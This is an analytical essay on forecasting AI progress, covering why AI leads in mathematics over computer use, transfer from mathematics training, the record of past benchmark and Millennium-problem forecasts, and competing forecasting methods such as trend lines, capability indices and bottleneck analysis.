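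Critics object that the evolutionary argument explains results only after they are known. *On Jaggedness* points out that AI has matched or surpassed people at recognising faces and producing language, and has made steady progress in social reasoning, though all of these were useful to our ancestors. It adds that evolution may have favoured scientific reasoning too. The argument can also easily fit either outcome for computer use. Spreadsheets are far more recent than arithmetic, so by this argument AI should find them easy to use. A defender can reply that using them depends on eyesight, which is ancient, but would probably have cited their recent invention if models had mastered them first. To use the argument for prediction, a forecaster would have to decide in advance how much each task depends on old abilities.

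The weaker claim, that human difficulty is a poor measure of AI difficulty, has better support. METR's time horizons assume that a task gets harder for AI in proportion to the logarithm of the time it takes a person. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 software tasks and 26 AI systems by fitting a flexible curve instead of a straight line. The curve was nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task was hardly more difficult for the AI systems than a two-minute one. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The comparison that put computer use about two years behind mathematics measured both in human time. If office tasks have a similar flat stretch, which nobody has tested, that comparison could overstate the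 gap.

People also tend to assume that someone who can do one hard thing can do others. The essay that quoted the mathematician Morris said AI lacked judgement, creativity and the ability to manage complexity, among other skills. One reader replied that anyone who proved a major conjecture would have to show all three. This is probably true of a person working alone. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't show whether it is true of AI, because Levent Alpöge guided the search and could have supplied judgement that the model lacked.

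### Whether the gains carry over

If training on mathematics taught models to reason in general, their other abilities should improve too. Huan and colleagues compared more than 20 public reasoning models and found that many had gained little outside mathematics. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better in other areas than models trained by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy worked solutions. But the public models also differed in size, data and design, so the researchers ran a controlled experiment.

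Researchers trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers. Another learned to imitate step-by-step solutions written by a larger model, after the researchers had discarded those with wrong answers. Both methods relied on answers in mathematics being easy to check.

| Test | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
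|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 13.0% | 55.7% | 52.0% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7% | 40.6% | 21.9% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7% | 65.4% | 68.6% |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 10.0% | 28.2% | 1.7% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |

The two methods produced similar scores in contest mathematics but very different scores in programming and following instructions. Imitation trains a model on text it would not have written itself, and Huan and colleagues found that it usually changed the model's internal representations more than the other method did. But on the tests that need little reasoning, the average change was almost the same for the two copies in the table (36.9 and 38.2), so the size of the change can't fully explain the difference in scores.

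The benefits of reinforcement learning also look broader than they were. The researchers divide the average relative gain on other tests by the average relative gain in mathematics, which gives about 80% for other reasoning tests and 29% for tests that need little reasoning. But a low starting score makes relative gains very large, and ACPBench and CoQA both started near 10%. Without those two tests, the figures fall to about 15% and 5%. The jump on ACPBench probably has little to do with mathematics. A third copy of the model, which imitated short solutions, improved only from 13% to 16% on the AIME but reached 69.3% on ACPBench. The original model may have been bad at giving its answers in the required form.

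Yin and colleagues varied the training prompts and the kind of reward. In AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, a model judges the quality of another model's open-ended answers.

| Test | Before training | Mathematics, checked answers | Chat, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, average of 2024–2026 | 7.7% | 14.3% | 11.7% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 58.5% | 82.9% | 82.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 4.3% | 29.9% | 61.2% |
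| Arena-Hard | 26.5% | 64.2% | 79.4% |

Training on mathematics improved programming by 24 points, even though the problems included almost no programming. It also improved open-ended answers, but much less than training on chat did. Adding more checkable questions did not close this gap. Another team's model, trained on 46 times as many questions from many subjects, scored 30.3% on AlpacaEval 2. Using a reward model on the mathematics problems raised the score only to 34.3%, so open-ended prompts mattered as well as the kind of reward. Training on half mathematics and half chat with one reward model kept most of the gains in both.

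These experiments used relatively short training and models far smaller than the leading ones, and neither tested agents that operate software. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) notes that most published work of this kind trains on a single field, typically mathematics or code, and reports gains in that field. *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (2026) comes closer to testing tool use. It found that reinforcement learning on mathematics accounted for most of the improvement on seven general reasoning tests, and that adding games gave a smaller gain. It also tested its models on WebShop, a simulated online shop. Partial-credit scores rose substantially, but all the models still rarely completed a purchase exactly as requested.

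## How forecasts of AI progress have fared

Most explanations for AI's lead in mathematics came after people had seen it. Several groups had made dated, numerical forecasts beforehand, and enough of those dates have passed to check the results. They don't consistently show mathematics arriving early and computer use arriving late.

### Low forecasts in 2021 and 2022

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group commissioned forecasts of the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks. Between 60 and 70 people took part through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Their first predictions were for 30 June 2022.

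| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, with images altered to mislead the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals, the ranges they thought had a 90% chance of containing the outcome. The best MATH score was 6.9% when they made their forecasts, and they did not expect it to pass 50% until 2025. Steinhardt, whose group had created the test, was surprised that they expected so much progress. Robustness to altered images was the only one of the four benchmarks on which progress was slower than forecast.

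Forecasters had little to extrapolate from, which explains the error better than weak incentives do. The published MATH scores came from GPT-2 and GPT-3, working without step-by-step reasoning. Weak incentives might still explain some of the error, since the average prize was about $20 a question. Hypermind's website also limited how wide some forecasts could be. But Steinhardt paid about $2,500 for a separate MATH forecast, without that limit, from Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record. The score a model reached in June 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

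The 50.3% result came out on the day the forecasts fell due. If it had come out a day later, the forecasters would have looked much more accurate.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, so its participants could have known about the jump on MATH. Some of the 169 participants were experts in the subjects of the questions, and others were superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened in AI.

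| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The participants were too optimistic about two climate technologies, so they weren't cautious about technology in general. The superforecasters' median forecast for the carbon dioxide removed by direct air capture in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was.

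A forecast can be reasonable even if an outcome given a 2.3% chance happens. Four such outcomes in the same direction are harder to excuse, but they aren't four separate mistakes, because three of them are scores on language benchmarks, and the same improvements in language models raised all three.

### The 2025 survey

Forecasters predicted benchmark scores for 2025 much more accurately. AI Digest, a website about AI, collected predictions from 421 people around the end of 2024, mostly through its newsletter and posts on X. They were not typical of the public, or even of AI researchers, since half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the best scores at the end of 2025.

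| Benchmark | Score when forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

In this survey, AI progress exceeded the forecast on easy computer tasks and matched it on hard mathematics. The best OSWorld score rose by 48 points, when forecasters had expected about 36. Someone who expected AI to keep surprising people at mathematics and disappointing them at computer use would have been wrong.

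Both results are a little less clear than they look. Two of the baselines changed during the survey because OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24% within a month of the benchmark's release. The median FrontierMath forecast was around 30% too low before the announcement and around 10% too high afterwards. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that 138 people predicted before o3 and 275 after it, so the overall median was near-perfect partly because it pooled two groups with opposite errors. The 24% was also OpenAI's own measurement, whereas the final score came from Epoch AI, which never measured o3 above 18.7%.

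On OSWorld, the more cautious forecasters thought the tasks would require good vision, a known weakness of language models. They underestimated how much of the test a model can do by typing commands. Epoch AI first recorded a score of 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, and the benchmark had also changed in July 2025. Both scores exceed the forecast, but the first does so by only about half as much as the second.

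The misses on the two other tests had different causes. Some forecasters expected AI companies not to publish high Cybench scores, because these would suggest that their models were dangerous. Others said that the test looked hard, without extending the existing trend. On SWE-bench Verified, many expected the usual rapid climb to near the maximum score, but models stalled a little lower.

Forecasts about the world outside benchmarks were less accurate. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Forecasters expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from medium to high, which it did.

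AI Digest and the AI Futures Project opened a similar survey for 2026 and stopped accepting new forecasts in January. Its final scores depend on the benchmark results at the end of the year.

### Checking the AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes a scenario in which AI automates AI research and then far surpasses people. Its many numerical predictions include scores of 65% on OSWorld and 85% on SWE-bench Verified for mid-2025.

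*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) judged that both predictions had come true a few weeks late. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62% on OSWorld at the end of September, and an agent that chose the best of ten tries reached 70% a few days later. Readers objected that the scenario had looked only four or five months ahead, so a month's delay meant progress was perhaps 20% to 25% slower than predicted. They also pointed out that the forecast was for the original OSWorld, while the new scores came from the corrected version.

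How well the SWE-bench forecast did depended even more on the test set-up. *Checking in on AI-2027* reports an August score of 80% for Claude Opus 4.1, which was allowed several parallel attempts. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives the same model 74.5%. The scenario had predicted a 13-point rise from 72%, so progress on the stricter count was only 2.5 points.

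The AI Futures Project estimated that progress across all its numerical predictions for 2025 had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Weighting all 15 predictions equally gives 75%, but seven of them concern computing power. The time-horizon result depends on which of two published curves is used for comparison. METR's 80% horizon for coding grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the project's model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the original graph, which contained an error.

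By mid-2026 the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%, according to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026). Progress may well have sped up, but the team had also dropped some older predictions from the calculation, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores. One of these, the SWE-bench prediction, was among the scenario's clearest misses. Dropping predictions whose date has passed is reasonable for tracking the current pace, but it makes the rise in the estimate a poor measure of acceleration.

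The scenario was also faster than its authors' median expectation, as one of them pointed out in the discussion of *Checking in on AI-2027*. Progress at 75% of its pace could therefore be close to what they expected.

### Two Millennium problems in three months

The largest recent forecasting errors concern mathematics. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of seven important problems, known as the Millennium Prize Problems. Mathematicians had solved one of them, the Poincaré conjecture, by the time the Forecasting Research Institute set up a panel of 339 AI experts in 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve another by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81%, and another quarter put it below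 30%.

For 2030, the median was only about 20% among both the experts and the panel's superforecasters. Forecasts were somewhat higher on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, even though its question was stricter and required an AI to work independently and its solution to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. In Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), only 17 forecasters answered, and together they gave this a 26.5% chance of happening before 2030, with a median date of December 2035. Forecasters expected the Riemann hypothesis to remain unsolved for much longer. In Metaculus' *Next Millenium Prize Problem solved by AI*, the median date for a solution by anyone was December 2059.

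On 8 September 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, with a proof in Lean. The problem asks whether the equations for smooth fluid motion can break down, and OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a proof that they can. A week earlier, the company had set an unreleased model to work on all six open Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said, "We didn't expect it to solve any," as quoted in The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

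Even after that result, superforecasters in a later wave of the expert panel gave only a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year, Williams reports. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came on 20 November. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

An unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis earlier in the year, which could have made this caution look sensible. But the attempt raised the proven share of the zeta function's zeros that satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to Anthropic. The size of that partial advance was probably a better clue than the failure, which would have misled forecasters who focused on it.

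These proofs have not yet settled the panel's question, however. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute says so, which requires publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. This took seven years for the Poincaré conjecture. The superforecaster, Dan Mayland, gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040, but only 2% for 2027, because a solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025 to qualify. His 2% forecast will almost certainly score well, even though AI solved such a problem in 2026.

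The wording could also make the answer differ from what most people would say happened. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's proof solves the Navier–Stokes problem as written but relies on an outside force acting on the fluid, which many experts had not imagined as part of the problem. For AI assistance to count as substantial, five specialists would have to agree that the AI's contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI. That could be contentious for the Riemann hypothesis, because Alessandro Maria Masullo has drafted a 900-page proof without AI, though mathematicians are still checking it.

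So the 20% forecast for 2030 may partly reflect the two-year rule, not just expectations of what AI could do. The rule matters much less for 2040, and it can't explain the superforecasters' 10% in autumn 2026 if that question accepted a machine-checked proof. People underestimated AI's mathematical ability in both cases, but it's uncertain by how much.

In 2025, the panel's median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts thought AI would reach 90% by then. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 98% on the benchmark's hardest tier. The forecasts covered the easier tiers, so AI has almost certainly passed both median forecasts four years early.

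### Forecasts made during 2026

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the same panel predicted METR's time horizon for software at 80% reliability. The longest measured horizon when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

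An increase from 1.5 to 3.4 hours over eight months is about 1.2 doublings, or one roughly every seven months. METR's earlier trend for software was a doubling about every four months. Extending that trend from 1.5 hours would have given about six hours by December. The experts were therefore predicting a slowdown, but within three weeks one new model had achieved most of the growth they predicted for the year. A single release can score unusually high by chance, so the May result doesn't prove that the faster trend would continue.

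In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who came third in the 2025 survey, forecast which tasks AI would be able to do by the end of the year. Cotra chose two tasks in each of five areas, giving AI an 80% chance of being able to do one and a 20% chance of being able to do a harder one. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports how these forecasts stood in mid-August.

| Area | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
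|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest 2026 olympiad problem: done | Write a paper fit for a top journal: arguably done |
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a skilled player at Slay the Spire 2: not done |
| Making games | Produce a simple two-hour visual novel: probably possible | Produce an excellent long text game: not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: close | Make a film good enough for festivals: not done |
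| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party: unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests: far off |

The results fit the pattern of strong mathematics and weak tool use well. Progress in mathematics was clearly ahead of Cotra's predictions, while progress in organising events was at best roughly in line with them. The journal paper counts as evidence for this pattern only if one judges the mathematics and not the writing, since several people doubted that AI could explain its results well enough to publish them.

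Overall, Cotra thought AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than predicted, but the number of completed tasks supports this less strongly. Five tasks given an 80% chance and five given a 20% chance imply about five successes by the end of December, so the three or four completed by mid-August are close to what steady progress would produce. Most of the surprise came from one area. Cotra also scored the list with help from two AI models and chose tasks that were easy to specify, which probably favours AI.

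### Judgement, crowds and trend lines

The 2022 tournament allows the most direct comparison of forecasting methods. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over the 38 resolved questions, despite their different records on AI. Individual members of both groups did no better than two very simple rules, one that predicted no change and another that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule, but not trend extrapolation.

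This doesn't mean that simple rules are best for forecasting AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* pools all 38 questions, many of which concerned rare disasters that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change works very well for such questions. For the MATH benchmark in 2021, that rule would have predicted a score of 6.9% and done worse than the forecasters.

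Extrapolation also requires enough data to establish a trend. When the 2025 survey opened, FrontierMath had a score of 2% followed within a month by one of 24%. A straight line through those points would have reached 100% in under four months. The forecasters sensibly ignored it and came close to the right answer. By spring 2026, METR's time horizon had a much longer history, and the experts would probably have done better by extending the trend. Statistical methods that predict a large model's score from the scores of smaller models need still more data, and none of these exercises tested them against human forecasters.

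Taking the median of many forecasts cancels out errors that differ from person to person, but not errors they share. On FrontierMath, people erred in both directions and the median was very accurate. On revenue, most people assumed it would double or triple each year, when it actually grew nearly fivefold, so the median was too low.

AI systems are becoming another source of forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant. Professionals still took the top four individual places. If such bots can also forecast AI progress well, they could update hundreds of forecasts after every new model, which no panel of experts has time to do.

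All these comparisons rest on few independent tests. The 2025 survey collected optional 80% intervals, and on FrontierMath 76.5% of the 132 valid ones contained the result. This is weak evidence of good calibration because all 132 concern one number, and a slightly different FrontierMath score could have made dozens of them wrong at once. Testing whether people's 80% intervals are reliable requires many unrelated questions. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts from four platforms. Collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were biased in some of the most consequential areas.

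Benchmark results are also related, because a single strong model can raise the scores on all of them. Epoch AI notes that results on the five benchmarks in the 2025 survey are quite correlated. If n forecast errors have the same variance and each pair has correlation ρ, their average is only as informative as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent errors. For five benchmarks and a correlation of 0.5, that is about 1.7 independent errors. The forecasters' success in 2025 and their failure in 2022 may therefore each reflect little more than one guess about the general pace of AI.

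The choice of questions also introduces bias. People tend to ask about a benchmark or problem when it's in the news, often because something has just changed. Mayland's forecast for the Millennium problems, for instance, relied heavily on a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that a solution might be a year and a half away. The remark was nearly right, but forecasters who follow the news will also hear many confident predictions that fail.

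Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that technical predictions have held up much better than political and cultural ones. The main example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo correctly predicted chatbots that write out their reasoning, followed by agents, and came close on the size of the largest training run in 2024. But people reread the scenario largely because so much of it came true, so a fair test of his method would also have to include forgotten scenarios from the same years.

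## What unevenness and sudden gains imply for a forecast

Past AI forecasts include serious underestimates and some very accurate predictions, and they don't show which method to use next. People who accept the same evidence about uneven abilities and sudden gains still disagree about how to forecast from it. Some extend the trend in each field separately, some rely on a single index of general ability, some reason from the data, feedback and computation a task requires, and some look for the weakest skill a job depends on.

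### Extending each field's own trend

People who forecast by extending trends argue that unevenness does little harm if each field gets its own trend line. If mathematics is far ahead of computer use, a forecaster with past scores for both doesn't need to explain the gap. Even Erdil, who criticises the method, thinks it is often more reliable for tasks that AI can already do to some minimal standard.

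The slope of METR's software trend changes little when uncertainty in the human task times is included. METR's analysis treats the time people need for each task as exactly known, although it often comes from a few attempts or an estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for that uncertainty, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less certain. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%.

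Errors in the level of a trend matter less to a forecaster than errors in its slope. If horizons double every four months, an error in their level by a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings and moves each predicted date by about five months. Wiblin says in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that the error could be larger. METR timed people who were new to the software they worked on, and an employee who knew it well might finish some tasks in a tenth of the time. A tenfold error would move the dates by about 13 months.

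The main objection to extrapolating trends is that their slopes change. According to Wiblin, horizons doubled every seven months until the middle of 2024 and every four months afterwards. Someone who extended the old trend for two years would have expected 11-fold growth, while the new pace gives 64-fold. Forecasters can correct the trend line as new results arrive, but only after the slope has changed.

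Extrapolating a trend requires data that measure the same thing throughout. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) began as an attempt to forecast when AI would reach particular milestones, but became an audit when the data proved inadequate. Some benchmark revisions had changed the scale, test procedures had changed, and many results depended on a small number of sources. Few records linked a system's abilities to the resources its developer had used. Tasks on which every model scores zero provide no trend to extrapolate, and these include many of the abilities that would surprise people most.

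### One index of general ability

If models that are good at one test are usually good at others, a forecaster can pool the tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which uses models that have taken several tests to work out how hard the tests are relative to each other. Each benchmark then has an S-shaped curve that converts a model's general ability, C, into an expected score:

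score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here D is the ability at which a model scores 50%, and a sets how steep the curve is. This offers a simple explanation for some sudden gains. Suppose a new model is five points better on the index than the old one, and two benchmarks each have D halfway between the two models. The same gain in general ability raises the score from 27% to 73% on a benchmark where a is 0.4, but only from 44% to 56% where a is 0.1.

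Benchmarks mostly rank models in similar ways, which supports pooling their scores. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and 0.68 between pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding. But including models from different years inflates these figures. Almost any test will rank a 2019 model below a 2025 one, so a high correlation across six years doesn't show that two tests would rank this year's models in the same order.

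The index is least helpful for comparing mathematics with computer use. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, one factor accounts for about half the variation in scores. The next largest factor, which is only borderline significant, gives positive weight to OSWorld and other agent benchmarks, and negative weight to FrontierMath Tier 4 and two tests of vision. The five models with the highest scores on this second factor were all versions of Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. A forecaster with only the index would therefore miss some of the difference between Claude and OpenAI's models.

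Epoch AI describes two possible reasons why a single factor explains so much of the variation in benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers pay to improve all of them at once. Both worlds produce similar scores, but they imply different forecasts for a skill that no company is working on. That skill should improve along with the others in the deep world but may hardly improve in the contingent one.

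Defenders of the index can reply that this matters little while companies have the money to work on everything. That is reasonable for popular skills over a year or two, but less so for unusual skills or when investment falls. Epoch AI suggests testing the question with a benchmark of something unusual that developers have not trained for, but nobody outside the companies knows what their training data contains.

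*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) makes a more basic objection. The claim that AI is improving twice as fast requires a scale on which each point represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius represents the same amount of warming. No measure of AI ability is like this. A model with a higher score is probably better, but the size of the gap may be a poor guide to how much better.

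This objection applies to one of the most discussed findings of 2026, which Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that abilities at Anthropic had been advancing at about twice their earlier rate since October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate uses Anthropic's own version of the index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* partly answers Lewis by finding that estimated ability had risen in a straight line over time, even though the method uses no information about dates. "Twice as fast" can therefore mean that each month brings two months of progress at the old pace, even if points on the index don't measure equal amounts of ability. This reading still assumes that the old trend would otherwise have continued.

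The same episode shows how easily a few points on an index can mislead. In July, Wiblin noted that Claude Mythos had brought six months of progress in three months, and that the pace had returned to normal over the next two. Wiblin suggested that a single, unusually large pretraining run explained this. According to Mowshowitz, that explanation still fits the public models alone, but it doesn't fit the internal models added since then.

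### Data, feedback and computation

Erdil would not use the trend lines to forecast tasks that AI cannot yet do. A 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng listed what AI could do at the time, and it included none of the abilities that stood out by 2025, such as programming, mathematics and reading comprehension. Anyone extrapolating from the table would have predicted improvements in the listed abilities and missed the new ones. Erdil sees the same mistake in the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would add 0.7% to economic output over ten years. Acemoglu started from tasks that language models could already help with, so his estimate leaves out whatever later systems will be able to do.

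Erdil's alternative starts from the human brain, which shows that a task is possible and roughly what it requires. The brain performs an estimated 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a 30-year-old has lived for about 10⁹ seconds, so about 10²⁴ operations of training should be enough. The training of large AI models passed that figure around 2023. Developers also have enough data for most tasks, so what they lack is a learning algorithm as good as the brain's.

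Nobody knows how much computation it will take to find such an algorithm. Erdil assumes that the answer lies between what the field has already used, at most about 10³⁰ operations, and 10⁴⁵, an upper limit on what evolution could have used. The estimate treats each factor of ten in that range as equally likely. If the total grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of the 15 factors of ten, which gives a 20% chance of success. Erdil halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the true figure should be higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

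The result depends heavily on an upper limit that nobody can check. If 10³⁵ operations were certain to be enough, the same calculation would give 60% before any discount. The calculation also gives a date for human-level AI as a whole, not for a particular task such as filling in a spreadsheet. For single tasks, Erdil's method mainly predicts the order in which AI will master them, starting with those that have plenty of data and easily obtained feedback. Even the order is uncertain, because nobody outside the companies knows how much training on checkable tasks improves performance on others. Wiblin counts this question among the four biggest disagreements about when AI will match people generally.

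Erdil replies that the alternative is worse. On robotics or remote office work, a straight line through today's low scores might reach human level only after decades or centuries, and benchmark scores have repeatedly failed to follow straight lines. This is a good reason not to give a new ability a probability near zero just because current models lack it, but a much weaker reason to choose 10% over 30%.

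### The weakest necessary skill

A forecast of what AI will do for a hospital or a business has to cover the whole job. Mollick, in *The Shape of AI* (2025), argues that a system works only as well as its worst component. In one example, researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews, detailed summaries of medical evidence. The work took two days instead of the usual 12 or so work-years, and the model was more accurate than the human reviewers. But it could not open supplementary files or email scientists for unpublished data. These gaps caused less than 1% of the errors, but a person still had to deal with them.

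Scores on separate tasks can therefore look far better than scores on whole jobs. Wiblin cites GDPval, OpenAI's set of well-defined tasks from 44 professions. AI graders preferred the human answer over Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time. On AA-Briefcase, which simulates a month of work with thousands of disorganised files, the same model met every requirement of a task only about 3% of the time. The tests differ in difficulty as well as length, so not all of this gap comes from weak links.

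Real businesses run by AI show where the models are weak. Andon Labs put an AI manager called Mona in charge of a café in Stockholm. Mona hired two baristas and arranged the electricity and broadband, but it also ordered 120 eggs even though the café could not cook them. In two months, the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. Another AI ran a shop in San Francisco and handled daily operations reasonably well, but it did almost no long-term strategic planning.

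Mollick expects progress to come in sudden jumps because developers concentrate on a weakness that holds back a whole system, and fixing it makes the system's other abilities usable. For example, language models could plan a good slide presentation for more than a year before they could produce attractive slides, because they had to build each slide by writing code. Better image generation in late 2025 let them draw the slides directly. Mollick advises watching such bottlenecks instead of benchmarks.

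However, people often identify the wrong bottleneck. In October 2025, according to Wiblin, many in the industry thought that AI agents could not do substantial jobs without a major advance, such as the ability to keep learning after training. Two months later, programmers were giving Claude Opus 4.5 long projects to do alone, though Wiblin could see no progress on continual learning. The most likely explanation is that errors at each step had become rare enough for long chains of steps to succeed. Mollick could reply that there was still a bottleneck and that removing it did bring a sudden gain, but to predict that gain in October 2025, a forecaster would have needed to know which bottleneck it was.

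Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than its abilities will. Two of them set out a similar view earlier in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet. In one of their examples, AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years. If a drug takes three years to discover and seven to test and approve, even instant discovery would only shorten the total from ten years to seven.

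Mollick also mentions clinical trials, and agrees that institutions change slowly. The disagreement is about how often an AI company can fix the limiting step. Making slides was a step it could fix, because the user needed nobody's permission to use a better image generator, but approving a drug is not. A sudden gain in ability should therefore have sudden effects where one person can adopt it alone, and slower ones where a regulator, an employer or a profession has to change its rules. Kapoor and colleagues don't treat those rules as fixed, and regard finding the bottleneck as the start of the analysis. A long-range forecaster also has to consider whether somebody will make trials faster.

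They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. Their evidence includes research papers written by AI agents, which expert reviewers clearly rejected. The rejections show that AI performs poorly on open-ended tasks, but not that the gap is widening. Wiblin points out that nobody has a unit for comparing progress on tidy tasks with progress on messy ones, so we don't know how the gap is changing.

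### A job with three parts

An uneven model can produce a sudden gain. Suppose a job needs mathematics, tool use and judgement, and a model gets the mathematics right 95% of the time, the tool use 40% and the judgement 60%. If the job fails whenever any part fails, and failures are independent, the model completes 0.95 × 0.40 × 0.60, or about 23%, of the jobs.

| Change | Mathematics | Tool use | Judgement | Whole job |
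|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 40% | 60% | 23% |
| Perfect mathematics | 100% | 40% | 60% | 24% |
| Better tool use | 95% | 90% | 60% | 51% |
| Better tool use and judgement | 95% | 90% | 90% | 77% |

Perfecting the mathematics adds only about one percentage point to the success rate, though it might make headlines. Better tool use more than doubles the rate. Judgement then becomes the weakest part, and unless it improves, the model can complete at most 60% of the jobs, even with no mistakes in the other two parts.

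The possibility of a jump also changes how a forecaster should state the result. Suppose tool use is equally likely to stay at 40% or reach 90% by next year, and the forecast for the whole job is 23% in the first case and 51% in the second. The average is 37%, which is 14 points away from either outcome. Publishing both outcomes with the chance of each is more informative.

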